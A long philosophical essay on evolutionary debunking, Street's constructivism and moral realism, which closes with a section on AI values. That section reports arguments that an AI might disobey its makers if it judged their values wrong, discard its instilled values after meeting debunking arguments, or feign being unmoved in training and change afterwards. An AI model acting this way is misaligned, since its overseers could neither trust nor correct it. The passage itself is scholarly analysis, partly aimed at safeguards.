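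Moore's open question argument is an objection to identifying goodness with lasting. If "good" named the property of lasting, then "Is what lasts good?" would be the same question as "Does what lasts last?", but only the first is worth asking. Moore concluded that goodness can't be any natural property.

Copp replies that two descriptions can pick out the same thing without our realising it. Someone who knows that a crowd has 796 people may still wonder whether it has 12,231 minus 11,435 people. Similarly, people understood the word "heat" long before they had any evidence that heat is the average energy of moving molecules. So Moore's question may be open even if the answer is yes.

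Copp suspects that people find the arguments of Hume and Moore convincing because they can't see how a natural fact could place anyone under an obligation. Some naturalists, including Brink, answer that moral facts give reasons only to people who care about things like injustice and other people's welfare, as most of us do. That answer is much less promising if moral facts are facts about which moral codes persist, because hardly anyone cares whether a code will last regardless of what it requires.

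A counterexample is a stronger objection to equating goodness with persistence than an open question is. Suppose that a slaveholding code loses 0.1 per cent of its followers each generation, while a code of equal freedom loses 0.3 per cent. If both start with the same number of followers, the slaveholding code has 88 per cent of the remaining followers after 1,000 generations. If goodness is persistence, the slaveholding code was the better one all along. And if a change in the climate reversed the two rates, the code of equal freedom would become the better one, even though slaves under the other code suffered exactly as much as before.

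Slavery lasted for thousands of years, so a defender of persistence can't easily reply that cruel codes don't last. Even if every cruel code eventually collapsed, the reply would give the wrong reason for condemning slavery. On this view, slavery is wrong because slaves revolt or free workers produce more, so it would have been fine if the slaves had been weaker or the plantations more efficient.

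Copp can do better, because he thinks a society can't meet its needs unless its members can meet theirs. If slaves are members of the society, a slaveholding code is unlikely to be ideal. But a society might treat all its members well and live by raiding its neighbours. Copp could reply that every society needs peace. Societies often do, but raiders who are strong enough may not, and his theory may then permit their raids, at least relative to their society.

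### A discovery like water and H<sub>2</sub>O?

The naturalist's best answer to the slaveholding example is that discoveries sometimes overturn firm convictions, such as the old belief that whales were fish. If we discovered that goodness was persistence, we might have to accept that we had misjudged the slaveholding code too.

But people accepted that water is H<sub>2</sub>O because this explained so much about water, such as why it forms when hydrogen burns. Persistence would similarly have to explain what we already know about goodness, and it doesn't seem to. For instance, we think agony counts against an action, and it counts just as much in a society that will be gone next year.

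The comparison with water also creates a problem for realists. On the usual view, "water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O because that is the stuff in the rivers and lakes around us. If the inhabitants of another planet used the same word for a different liquid in their own rivers, they wouldn't be disagreeing with us. But if rational lions said that killing a rival's cubs was good, we would think they were disagreeing with us. If "good" referred to whatever our own attitudes happened to fix on, much as "water" refers to the stuff in our rivers, the naturalist would have made the rigidifying move and escaped Moore's argument by giving up what Street calls realism.

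Copp can avoid this because he explains moral truth by what morality is for instead of by what people have used the word "wrong" to describe. He could judge the lions' code by whether it served the needs of lion society. The lions could then be mistaken about their own morality. But they might also be right, in which case killing the cubs would be permissible for lions.

### Persistence as a limit on moral codes

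A more cautious naturalist can say that persistence is only one constraint on morality. If a code told everyone to give away all their food as soon as they got it, people who followed it would starve, so it couldn't help them live together, which is what Copp thinks morality is for. The constraint would rule out some codes without implying that the longest-lasting one is the best.

The constraint still needs a moral premise, perhaps that morality can't require what people are unable to keep up. That is plausible, since most of us think nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but a code can die out without requiring anything impossible. People in the childless settlement can follow their code until the last of them dies. A village of pacifists may live by its principles for centuries before raiders conquer it, and it is hard to see how the conquest could show that the pacifists were wrong.

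The constraint is therefore most convincing for codes that fail by their own standards. The people who give away all their food presumably want to help the hungry, but they soon have nothing left to give. The childless and the pacifists, however, may foresee how things will end and still think their code worth following.

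## Does constructivism fare better, and what happens if agents can change all their values?

Suppose the pacifists see the raiders coming and wonder whether to keep to their principles. A constructivist would answer that it depends on what else they value. If their other attitudes support non-violence even when it means being conquered, they have reason to stay peaceful, however short-lived their code is. Street thinks this kind of view avoids the dilemma she sets for realists.

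### How the antirealist escapes

Like many realists, Street thinks it is no coincidence that breaking a bone is bad and that selection led people to think so. But she reverses the tracking account's explanation, on which the moral truths came first and influenced which attitudes evolved. She thinks the attitudes came first and the moral truths depend on them. On her view, selection, along with culture and many other causes, gave people a "starting fund" of evaluative attitudes, and moral truth is whatever survives when people test those attitudes against each other. People mind broken bones because of how their ancestors evolved. Their judgement that broken bones are bad holds up against everything else they value, and for Street that is enough to make it true.

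A biologist could not refute this account, because Street leaves it to scientists to discover where people's attitudes came from. If rice farming turned out to explain those attitudes better than natural selection does, she would only have to change her description of their history.

She writes that "before life began, nothing was valuable". Creatures then started to value things because those that valued certain things tended to survive. Once people had complicated sets of values, they could discover that something was worth caring about before they cared about it, because their other attitudes already implied that it was.

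They could also make mistakes. Street's example is a man who takes someone's membership of another group as a reason to treat them worse. He is mistaken if he would give up this judgement in reflective equilibrium. Suppose he also believes that nobody should suffer for an accident of birth, and knows that he would have belonged to the other group if he had been born across the river. His bias is then a mistake by the standard of his own values, whether or not he has noticed. But his neighbour may share the bias and also believe that birth ought to decide how people are treated. If none of the neighbour's other values count against the bias, he is not mistaken. So Street can explain how an evolved bias can be an error, but her view doesn't guarantee that it is an error for everyone who has it.

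### Humean constructivism

Street developed the view in later papers. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), she points out that earlier constructivists, such as Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, took some reasons for granted and constructed others from them, without explaining the reasons they started with. Street applies the method to all reasons. Her definition, quoted in Greif's *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025), is roughly that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if, and because, the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons.

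Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, argues that this appeal to a practical standpoint, the point of view of anyone who values something, whatever it is, defines constructivism. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, discuss Street's example of a woman who values counting blades of grass and so has reason to buy a calculator.

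Street also imagines two simple creatures, one that values only its own survival and another that values only its own death. Both come across a plant that they don't know is poisonous. The first has reason to leave the plant alone and the second has reason to eat it. Neither creature's value is correct or incorrect, because the creature has no other values to test it against. Each can be wrong only about how to achieve its value, but a creature with several values can also be wrong about what to value.

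The method needs rules for testing one value against another. If Street ruled out cruel values from the start, she would be relying on the kind of independent moral truth she rejects, so she takes her rules from what it is to value something at all. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) describes one of her examples, in which someone says she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately and knows she can do so only by plane, but sees no reason at all to board one. Street thinks this person doesn't really judge that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome, much as someone without children isn't really a parent. She doesn't think the person is making a moral mistake.

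Values often conflict, and it is doubtful that the idea of valuing can settle which should win. In Street's example, a woman wants to eat a bowl of chilli and also wants a long life, but doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she is dangerously allergic. Street says the value that is more deeply the woman's own wins, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other values. Greif replies that a smoker who puts his enjoyment ahead of his health, though he cares more about his health, may be irrational but hasn't stopped valuing things.

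It is also unclear how to compare one strong value with several weaker ones. Suppose we could score each value's depth, and a value that scores 8 conflicts with three that score 4 each. If the deepest value takes priority, the first prevails, but if we add up the scores, the other three prevail with a total of 12. Someone could understand what valuing is and still pick the wrong method.

### Korsgaard's Kantian version

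Korsgaard thinks that being an agent commits a person to some morality. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, and they answer by relying on some conception of who they are, such as a parent or a citizen. They need such a conception only because they are reflective creatures who have to act for reasons. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who acts for a reason implicitly values being such a creature, which she calls valuing one's humanity, and that consistency then requires them to value the humanity of others.

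If Korsgaard is right, evolution could have given people very different feelings without changing the core of morality. Rational lions who thought hard enough would discover that they had to respect other rational lions, and perhaps humans too.

Street calls her own view Humean because she denies that valuing as such has any moral content. The weakest step in Korsgaard's argument seems to be the one from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone else's. A chess player who wants to win has to value her own ability to play well, but she doesn't have to value her opponent's. Korsgaard can reply that reasons are essentially public, so nobody can treat her own humanity as a source of reasons without treating other people's that way too. But a Humean will ask whether the public nature of reasons is part of acting for a reason or a moral assumption Korsgaard has added.

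In *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), Street accepts the implication that someone who had entered the world with "a radically different set of values" would also have had radically different reasons.

### Caligula and the lions

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula whose goal is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula has his facts right, and nothing else he cares about counts against torture. On Street's view, he has most reason to torture people.

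Street accepts this and argues that it is less shocking than it sounds. She suggests separating whether torture is immoral from what Caligula has most reason to do. Torture may be immoral in the ordinary sense of the word even if he has every reason to engage in it. He is also very unlike the cruel people we know of. Most of them love somebody or resent being hurt themselves, so they have attitudes that might condemn what they do. Since other people's reasons depend on their own attitudes, nearly everyone else can have conclusive reason to stop him.

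Greif objects that, if Street is right, it makes no sense to ask whether torturing children for fun is wrong without saying for whom. He concludes that her theory is a familiar kind of relativism rather than a new position. Street does avoid one version of relativism, on which the truth of a claim about Caligula's reasons depends on who makes it. On her view, it depends on Caligula's own attitudes. But this means that if his attitudes support torture, anyone who says he has no reason to torture people is mistaken.

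The objection is that Caligula is making a mistake even if nobody can persuade him of it, so pointing out that a realist couldn't persuade him either doesn't answer it. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, notes that Street recognises that the Darwinian Dilemma isn't enough to establish antirealism. She also has to show that Caligula's reasons are easier to accept than the problems she finds in realism. Reasonable people could disagree about that comparison, and evolutionary biology can't settle it.

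Whole species could differ in the same way. If nothing in the outlook of rational lions counts against killing a rival's cubs, a lion who kills them may be doing what he has most reason to do. Humans who care about the cubs may have just as much reason to protect them. A realist would say at least one side is wrong about what the lion ought to do, while a constructivist can say that both sides are right about their own reasons and that they will have to fight or bargain.

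Street has compared the realist's confidence in human morality to believing that one has won a lottery. *Moral lottery* (2011) replies by asking how a realist would assess an alien species. If she knew nothing else about the aliens, she would have no reason to expect their morality to be reliable. But if she learned from their beliefs and behaviour that they were generally sympathetic and tried to promote the wellbeing of other sentient creatures, she could be reasonably confident that they were on the right track, whatever had caused their beliefs. A constructivist could study the same aliens to learn what they had reason to do, but she wouldn't count their kindness as a sign that they had got things right. The realist's method seems natural, but it works only if she may already trust her own view that kindness is good, and Street disputes that she may.

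The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who defends Humean constructivism, says that history and relations between people went on developing morality after evolution had given it a start. So moral truths might differ between human societies as well as between species. According to *Objectivity and Idolatry*, Street has since tried to show that objective moral rules are the only solution to the problem of loss, which everyone faces. If that worked, it would bring her view closer to Korsgaard's. The paper suggests that wishful thinking explains the belief in objective morality at least as well.

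### Does the dilemma also undermine constructivism?

Street argues that naturalists have to rely on evolved value judgements to work out which natural facts are the moral ones. In note 57 of her 2006 paper, she considers a similar objection to her own view. Antirealists may also have to rely on evolved judgements to conclude that moral truth depends on attitudes, and their theory would then be no more trustworthy than the realist's.

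Street replies by imagining an alien investigator who clearly has evaluative concepts but values entirely different things from us. The alien could still become an antirealist for exactly the same reasons as a human, possibly including the Darwinian Dilemma. If so, the case for antirealism doesn't rest on human values. Street assumes that the alien shares our standards for what to believe. She admits that this complicates matters, because she thinks the dilemma applies to those standards too.

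Berker answers by imagining a different alien, whose most certain belief is that an ideally coherent Caligula has no conclusive reason to torture people for fun. This alien would not be committed to antirealism. So investigators' values can affect which theory they should accept, even if Street's own alien happens to agree with her.

Berker also denies that anyone can derive Humean constructivism from the idea of valuing without a further judgement about reasons. Suppose I think that Bill must get to Rome today and that he can get there only by plane. Then by my lights Bill has reason to board a plane, but it doesn't follow that he really has one. Street needs the further premise that when a person judges her own case, what she has reason to do by her own lights is what she really has reason to do. This premise is plausible, but someone who fully understands what valuing is can deny it. Berker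 reports that Street no longer thinks her theory is true simply in virtue of the concepts involved.

He concludes that Street is in much the same position as the realists who offer third-factor replies. Enoch connects evolved beliefs with moral truth by assuming that survival is good, and Street does so by assuming that attitudes make things good, so if Enoch's assumption begs the question, hers does too.

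Her explanation also works best for a person's judgements about her own present reasons, which Street thinks are mostly true because they help to make themselves true. But other people's reasons depend on their own attitudes, and a person's reasons ten years ago depended on the attitudes she had then. Street could say that a shared evolutionary history has given people similar attitudes, so they are usually right about each other's reasons. Berker replies that people disagree too much for that, and that an appeal to shared history wouldn't cover creatures with a different one. A better answer is that we can find out what others value and work out their reasons from there. But this requires us to know already that reasons depend on attitudes. A realist who knew that pain was bad could work out moral truths from facts about pain in the same way.

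*Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* argues that Street cannot consistently hold both that constructivism is true from every practical standpoint and that reasons for belief depend on standpoints. Greif makes the related point that some people might have reason to believe Street's theory while others, with different standards, might not.

Berker seems right that neither side can defend its basic assumption without relying on some judgement about reasons. Street's assumption explains more. If it is true, creatures with almost any history will be roughly right about their own reasons, whereas Enoch's assumption gives this result only for creatures whose values promote survival. But this consequence, though welcome, isn't much evidence that Street's theory is true.

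### Replacing every attitude

Street's theory is about creatures whose attitudes are hard to change. Applying it to an agent that can replace any of its attitudes extends her view, and she does not make the claims below.

Mara runs a refuge that saves 100 injured birds a year. Her concern for animals, her hatred of cruelty and her sense of duty support one another. She can swap them for an equally coherent set of values on which all that matters is having as many descendants as possible. If she does, she will close the refuge and spend the money on raising children. The swap would be terrible by her present values but excellent by the new ones.

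On Humean constructivism, a person's reasons at a given time depend on her attitudes at that time. Before the swap, Mara therefore has conclusive reason not to make it, like the book-loving agent the arsonist wanted to alter. If she goes ahead, she makes a mistake. But once she has swapped, her new values determine her reasons, and she has no reason to change back. There is no neutral standpoint from which to compare the two sets of values.

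Mara's present values won't always give her reason to keep them. Suppose she expects to save 600 birds by running the refuge for six more years, and a donor offers to save 1,000 if she makes the swap. If she cares most about how many birds are saved, she should accept, although she will then stop caring whether the donor keeps his word.

Mara could also erase all her old values before choosing new ones. She would then have no reason to do anything, including choosing. *Constructivism about reasons part 3* (2010), a summary of Street's 2008 paper, describes "radical choice", which is choice for no reason, and suggests that such a choice may be involved in taking up a practical standpoint in the first place. Mara's new values would then be neither a mistake nor an achievement, and any mistake she made would be in erasing the old ones.

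This gives agents like Mara a disturbing way out of their obligations. Tom, who could easily repay his loan, might erase every attitude that gives him a reason to repay it. While he still has those attitudes, they also give him a reason not to erase them, since erasing them is another way of not paying. Once they are gone, the debt gives him no reason to do anything. A realist would say that he still ought to pay. Korsgaard could say so too, because she thinks nobody who acts for reasons can give up the commitment to humanity. Her disagreement with Street therefore matters more for agents who can change everything else about themselves.

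Such agents would also make it harder to say what counts as a mistake. Greif describes a smoker who values his health more than smoking, says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking. He may be acting against his values, or he may have just changed them, and Greif doesn't think Street can tell these cases apart. With ordinary people we often can, because a smoker who had stopped caring about his health wouldn't be frightened by a cough next winter. But Mara could change her values at the moment she acted, so that she never acted against them. The only mistakes of this kind she could make would be in changing her values.

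Judging the past also becomes difficult. Greif imagines a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets joining. He has learned no new facts since, and when he joined he had no other values strong enough to count decisively against it. On Street's view, he had no conclusive reason not to join. He can still judge by his present values that what he did was terrible, and he may have every reason to make amends. This covers much of what people mean by regret, but not the thought that he ought to have acted differently at the time.

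If Mara kept switching back and forth, she might undo her own plans. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In one version, his preferences change at midnight, so he schedules an agonising operation for Tuesday and bitterly regrets it that day. Street says that the earlier and later stages of such a person would in effect be at war. Similarly, Mara might lock her savings in a trust for birds one month and hire a lawyer to break it the next, with good reason each time.

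### Would selection decide what is true for successors?

Suppose there are a million agents like Mara, half with her original values and half with the new ones. If those who want descendants grow in number by 1 per cent more each generation than the others, they will outnumber them by about 1,000 to one after 700 generations. It will then be true for nearly everyone alive that having more descendants is what matters, and in that sense selection will have determined what is true for them.

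It won't have made this true for the few who still care about birds, or given them any reason to switch. But a Humean constructivist thinks selection helped produce our values in the same way it produced the majority's, so she can't call theirs less genuine on that ground. She can say that such a future would be bad by the values people have now, and that they therefore have reason to prevent it.

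Selection can still favour mistaken values, because it depends on what agents do. On this view, whether a value is correct depends on what the agents' attitudes imply when tested against each other. Suppose some successors spread quickly because they treat outsiders badly, although they also believe that nobody should suffer for an accident of birth. Selection would then favour a bias that is mistaken by their own standards.

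Suppose that those who lose the belief about accidents of birth spread faster still, because they exploit outsiders without hesitating. Their descendants may end up like the followers of the family code who saw nothing wrong with breaking promises to outsiders. On a Humean view, the bias would then no longer be a mistake for them, even though nobody had found a better argument for it and outsiders suffered as much as before.

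## If some values are attractors, is that evidence about moral truth?

Suppose those descendants meet two other civilisations, one that evolved from solitary sea creatures and one of machines whose builders died out. If all three held the same values, a realist might conclude that they had discovered the same moral truths. Street asks realists why evolved values should match independent moral truths. Agreement between agents with such different origins might help answer her, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing explained it.

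But selection could explain this agreement. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly face something like the neighbours' game, whatever they are made of, and those that never return favours will tend to do badly. Agreement therefore supports moral realism only to the extent that it is more likely if agents can discover moral truths than if selection alone shaped their values.

### Shared insight or shared selection?

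We can measure the support with Bayes's rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds of a hypothesis:

odds of insight afterwards = odds of insight beforehand × (chance of the agreement with insight / chance of the agreement under selection alone).

"Insight" here means that independent moral truths exist and agents can recognise some of them by thinking, although selection also affects what they value. If the agreement is equally likely with or without insight, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however striking the agreement is.

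Suppose an observer gives insight a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, before she meets any civilisations. She looks for two values: returning favours, which helps nearly any social agent, and protecting creatures that can do nothing in return, which uses up resources and brings no advantage. She thinks each civilisation has a 95 per cent chance of returning favours if there is insight and a 90 per cent chance if there isn't. For protecting the powerless, the chances are 50 per cent with insight and 20 per cent without. The numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that the civilisations develop separately unless they copy each other.

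| What she finds | Chance with insight | Chance under selection alone | Probability of insight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three return favours | 86% | 73% | 23% |
| All three protect the powerless | 12.5% | 0.8% | 80% |
| One protects the powerless, and the others copied it | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| None protects the powerless | 12.5% | 51% | 6% |

The agreement about favours barely changes her mind, because selection would probably have produced it anyway. The agreement about the powerless raises her confidence from 20 per cent to 80. So the more fully selection explains an attractor, the weaker the evidence it provides about moral truth. Agreement on a value that makes survival harder is much better evidence than agreement on a useful one.

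The third row has only one independent discovery instead of three, so the evidence is much weaker. The chances shown are for the first civilisation, since the others would have copied it either way. Realists who would count agreement as evidence of insight also have to count the absence of agreement, as in the last row, as evidence against insight. That absence would matter less if selection had wiped out most of the civilisations that acted on truths that made survival harder, since observers would then seldom find agreement on those truths even if insight were common.

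Much depends on the 20 per cent chance that a civilisation without insight protects the powerless. A value that hinders survival or reproduction can be a side effect of one that helps. For example, creatures that respond to their own babies' cries may also respond to an injured bird. If such side effects raised the chance to 40 per cent, agreement among all three civilisations would raise the probability of insight to only 33 per cent.

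Korsgaard's constructivism could also explain the agreement. If anyone who acts for reasons must on reflection value other agents, then agents should tend to reach that conclusion whatever their origin, even if no moral truth exists independently of them. Agreement on costly values might therefore count against Street's constructivism without favouring realism over Korsgaard's.

We also can't tell from agreement which values are true unless we already have some moral beliefs. Suppose all three civilisations tortured prisoners, even though doing so greatly harmed them. An observer with no moral views would have as much reason to think they had discovered a duty to torture as she would have had to think they had discovered a duty to be kind if they had all been kind instead. Most of us would look for another explanation, but only because we already believe that torture is wrong.

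### Will moral truth make any difference?

Buhler (2023), in *What values will control the Future?*, a series of posts about the values of powerful civilisations, doubts that such civilisations will do what is objectively right. In one of the posts, *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*, he lists seven conditions that agents would have to meet:

1. There is a moral truth.
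2. It is possible to find it and recognise it.
3. The agents find something that they take to be a moral truth.
4. They accept it unconditionally, even if it is very counterintuitive.
5. It really is the moral truth.
6. They succeed in acting on it.
7. They go on doing so forever.

If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of all seven holding would be about 21 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be less than 1 per cent. But it would be a mistake to give every condition the same low chance without considering how they are related, because a civilisation careful enough to identify the moral truth would probably also be good at acting on it.

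Buhler also argues that even if many agents accepted the moral truth, others with values better suited to expansion might outgrow them, as a carefree group might outgrow a humane one. He sees no reason to expect the true values to be the most competitive.

If Buhler's title were exactly right, each outcome would be just as likely whether or not there were a moral truth. The fraction in Bayes's rule would always be 1, so nothing that happens could be evidence about moral truth. The last row of the table would no longer count against realists, since they could no longer expect agreement, but the second row would no longer support them either.

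Buhler's argument doesn't establish anything so strong. One commenter replied that humans fail the last four conditions, yet moral facts sometimes influence them in ways that matter. Buhler agreed and said he hadn't meant to deny it. Someone may reject part of the moral truth, misunderstand another part and often fail to act on the rest, but still free her slaves because slavery is wrong. Small influences can also add up, as the steady pressure of argument did among the flexible learners. However, the commenter's reply assumes that moral facts influence people, which Street disputes.

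Wei Dai made a different objection, suggesting that a civilisation can't become really powerful unless it can "do philosophy" and is generally moved by the results. Philosophers helped to invent logic and science, which made some societies much stronger. If the same ability leads agents to moral truths, selection among civilisations would favour those that find them. This would be a tracking account of future values. It would be more promising than the one Street rejects, because it concerns agents who reason deliberately rather than ancestors who only had to feed their young.

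Buhler said this had changed his mind somewhat, but that it would require the orthogonality thesis to be almost completely false, since powerful agents with other goals would have to be rare. Another commenter observed that the West gained its power through conquest and genocide, and that logic and science helped it build better guns. That seems a serious problem for Dai's suggestion, because a society can be persuaded by philosophical arguments about proof and evidence while ignoring those about its victims.

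### Huemer's argument from history

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), Huemer argues that societies have become more liberal over the centuries because liberal values are correct. By liberal values he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing needless violence and coercion.

Huemer's evidence covers many different practices. In Europe, the murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. By modern standards, no country was a democracy in 1800, but about half were when he wrote. In 1804, the sitting vice president of the United States killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over some disparaging remarks. Duelling has since lost support, as have slavery, torture, empire and the exclusion of women from voting. Huemer can think of hardly any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

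He gives debunkers who appeal to genes three options. If liberal values have always helped people to reproduce, they should have become common long before the last few centuries. If they never have, selection can't explain why people hold them. If they have only recently begun to help, they have spread far too fast for selection to explain, since there is no sign that American racists started having fewer children in the 1960s. He adds that liberal values oppose the biases that selection would have favoured, such as preferring one's own group and admiring conquest. In the table's terms, he is claiming that the historical agreement is like the agreement about the powerless.

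Culture can change faster than genes, but Huemer thinks appealing to culture only raises the question of why so many cultures changed in the same direction. His answer is that people who are slightly less biased than their neighbours start the reforms. John Locke, for example, saw that religious persecution was wrong but still opposed tolerating atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's reform, the next one was easier to imagine. Huemer expects reformers to succeed fairly often, because they argue better than their opponents and tend to have more influence.

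On this account, the injustice of slavery helps to explain abolition because, if people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, we can predict that they will eventually condemn an unjust practice. The injustice itself didn't physically cause anything. The prediction assumes that people can recognise moral truths by reason, which Huemer defends by comparing ethics with mathematics. So someone who rejects the comparison has to ask whether history alone gives her a reason to change her mind.

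### Did wealth do it?

In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson argues that rising wealth explains the shift toward liberal values better than moral learning does. Richer nations tend to have more liberal values, and nations become more liberal as they get richer, although the richer people within a nation are not especially liberal. This last detail answers one of Huemer's arguments, that wealth can't explain liberal values because the aristocrats of the past were rich and oppressive, since those aristocrats lived in poor societies.

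Huemer also considers whether a gene makes people liberal when their whole society is prosperous. He objects that prosperous societies haven't existed for long enough for selection to produce one. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, answers that no such gene is necessary, just as no special gene is needed to explain why people take an aeroplane when they are in a hurry and a bus when they want to save money.

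The dialogue suggests that wealth makes it easier to be good by removing temptations. A rich person seldom shoplifts, because she would gain little by it. Similarly, the American South could grow cotton and the North couldn't, so Northerners had less to lose by condemning slavery. One character expects people to come to respect animals deeply as soon as somebody invents a good substitute for meat.

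She also asks what Huemer would have said in 1750, after three centuries of European countries acquiring more and more colonies. By his method, he might have concluded that colonialism was an objective moral truth. This is a little unfair, since he relies on a coherent set of changes over a much longer period, but it shows how easily one can mistake a temporary trend for the discovery of a moral truth.

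The changes are also less independent than they look. Opponents of slavery supplied arguments to opponents of racism, and campaigners for women's rights borrowed the language of both. The American Revolution encouraged the French one, and India's independence movement inspired others. The table's third row therefore applies better to this evidence than the second, even if the reforms began with an insight.

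Hanson adds that we have seen "change, not convergence". If three societies score 1, 3 and 5 for liberalism and later score 5, 7 and 9, they have all moved the same way without getting closer to agreement. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues, in reply to the philosopher Michael Smith, that even real convergence might have nothing to do with good reasoning. Realists would still have to show that people had come to agree for the right reasons. In *Moral Teleology*, Hanno Sauer accepts that there has been moral progress but argues that cultural evolution explains it and realism can't.

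Huemer's account of reformers has another weakness. He says that people who see through their society's errors tend to hold influential positions, but also that the rich and secure were usually the oppressors. Influential people may be better at questioning customs, but they often have more to gain from keeping them.

These objections leave the liberal trend as some evidence for moral insight, though not much. We would learn more by seeing what happened to liberal values if the wealth disappeared. Alexander's sceptical character predicts that the old morality would return almost at once if civilisation collapsed. If Huemer's comparison with science is right, people should keep at least some of what they have learned, just as doctors who became poor would still believe in germs.

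### Could any observation show that values have improved?

A more radical view is that values evolve by becoming more adaptive, and that no observation could show that they had become better. Every society judges the past by its own values, so it will nearly always think it has improved. If people decided that their ancestors' values were superior, they would adopt those values and again think their own were the best. Defenders of this view challenge believers in progress to describe a society that keeps its own values for a hundred years while believing that its ancestors' were better.

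Some explanations of moral reform look at who profited. In the northern United States, for instance, the growing season was short, so farmers found it cheaper to hire workers as needed than to keep slaves all year. But Mexico and many tropical colonies abolished slavery before the United States did, without a cold climate or the farm machines that later made slaves less profitable. Economic interests may have helped abolition in all these places, but no single economic explanation fits them all.

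The claim about observation would also imply that we can have no evidence of progress in astronomy, since it is just as hard to imagine people who think for a century that their ancestors had truer beliefs about the stars, yet keep their own. Nobody accepts that conclusion. The challenge may also not be so hard to meet, because people can sincerely admire a standard and keep failing to live up to it. The ancient Greeks told of a golden age from which people had declined, and Hindu tradition describes a similar decline through four ages.

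The view is right that our feeling of having better values than our great-grandparents is almost worthless as evidence, because we would feel this way whether values were improving or merely drifting. But other observations could still be evidence of moral insight. If societies that had never met accepted the same reform after considering the same arguments, despite the sacrifices it required, that would be much more likely with such insight than without it.

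### Would AI systems come to share human values?

An AI system's agreement with human values would be better evidence of moral truth if the system had developed its values without learning ours. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to behave in approved ways. When such a system says that cruelty is wrong, it may be repeating what it has read, like the civilisations that copied the first one.

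In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) distinguishes two reasons for expecting AI systems to share human values without being forced to. One is moral realism. If moral truths are like mathematical truths, humans, machines and extraterrestrials could all discover the same ones. Sekatskaya points out that a system that discovered these truths might have a duty to disobey its makers if they had given it the wrong values.

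The other reason is what she calls evolutionary realism. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies separately because they both swim, and intelligent social agents may likewise arrive at similar norms, such as a rule against killing members of their own group, because they all need to cooperate. This view doesn't require the norms to be true independently of all agents, so despite its name, it is a prediction about attractors and not moral realism in Street's sense.

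Both views predict that AI systems will value cooperation while they benefit from it, so observing this wouldn't help us choose between the two. The views differ about what could happen when a system no longer needs people. Sekatskaya says that evolutionary convergence depends on cooperation remaining useful to both sides, as it does in the neighbours' game. A realist can hope that a system would still see that it ought not to harm people who had nothing to offer it.

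Sekatskaya asks why a system that could rewrite itself wouldn't delete its concern for humans. She compares this to taking a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. Most people would refuse it, even for a reward, because they care about babies now. She thinks an AI system might refuse too, provided that it really identified with its values and had legal rights that protected it from coercion. But a cruel agent could refuse a pill that would make it kind for the same reason, so refusal shows that an agent is attached to its values but not that those values are true.

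An AI system might also change its values because of an argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what could happen if a system with acceptable values came across evolutionary debunking arguments. It might decide it had no good reason to keep the values people gave it, because those values came from evolved creatures. It might also distrust them simply because its makers had chosen them.

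Hiding the arguments from AI systems probably wouldn't work. The premises are scattered through the writing that these systems learn from, and a capable system could work out the arguments itself. If it noticed that its makers had removed the relevant material, it might infer that they feared the arguments were sound.

Teaching a system how to respond has risks too. If developers train it to give up bias against other species because that bias grew out of tribal feeling, it might also give up special concern for friends and family for the same reason. A system could also pretend to be unmoved during training and change its values afterwards, like a child in a strict religious home who hides her doubts until she leaves. Or it might look for debunking arguments that would give it the values it prefers.

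Constructivism doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a person believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if she knew how it had evolved and thought it through. On a simple constructivist view, evidence about how the belief evolved then counts against it. A constructivist AI system might therefore still have reason to revise its values.

Dale and Saad think it is safer for AI systems to change their values too little than too much. A safe system could become dangerous by responding wrongly to one philosophical argument, whereas responding correctly won't be enough to make a dangerous one safe. Too much caution is also easier to fix later, if people can still correct the system. These reasons for caution apply whether or not the debunking arguments are sound.

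Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. To test it, researchers might invent evidence that debunks the belief that early death is bad, then ask the members whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing. Their example uses three copies of GPT-4, trained to reason like people with very different views. However, copies of one model may share mistakes that this training doesn't remove, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among systems that had developed separately.
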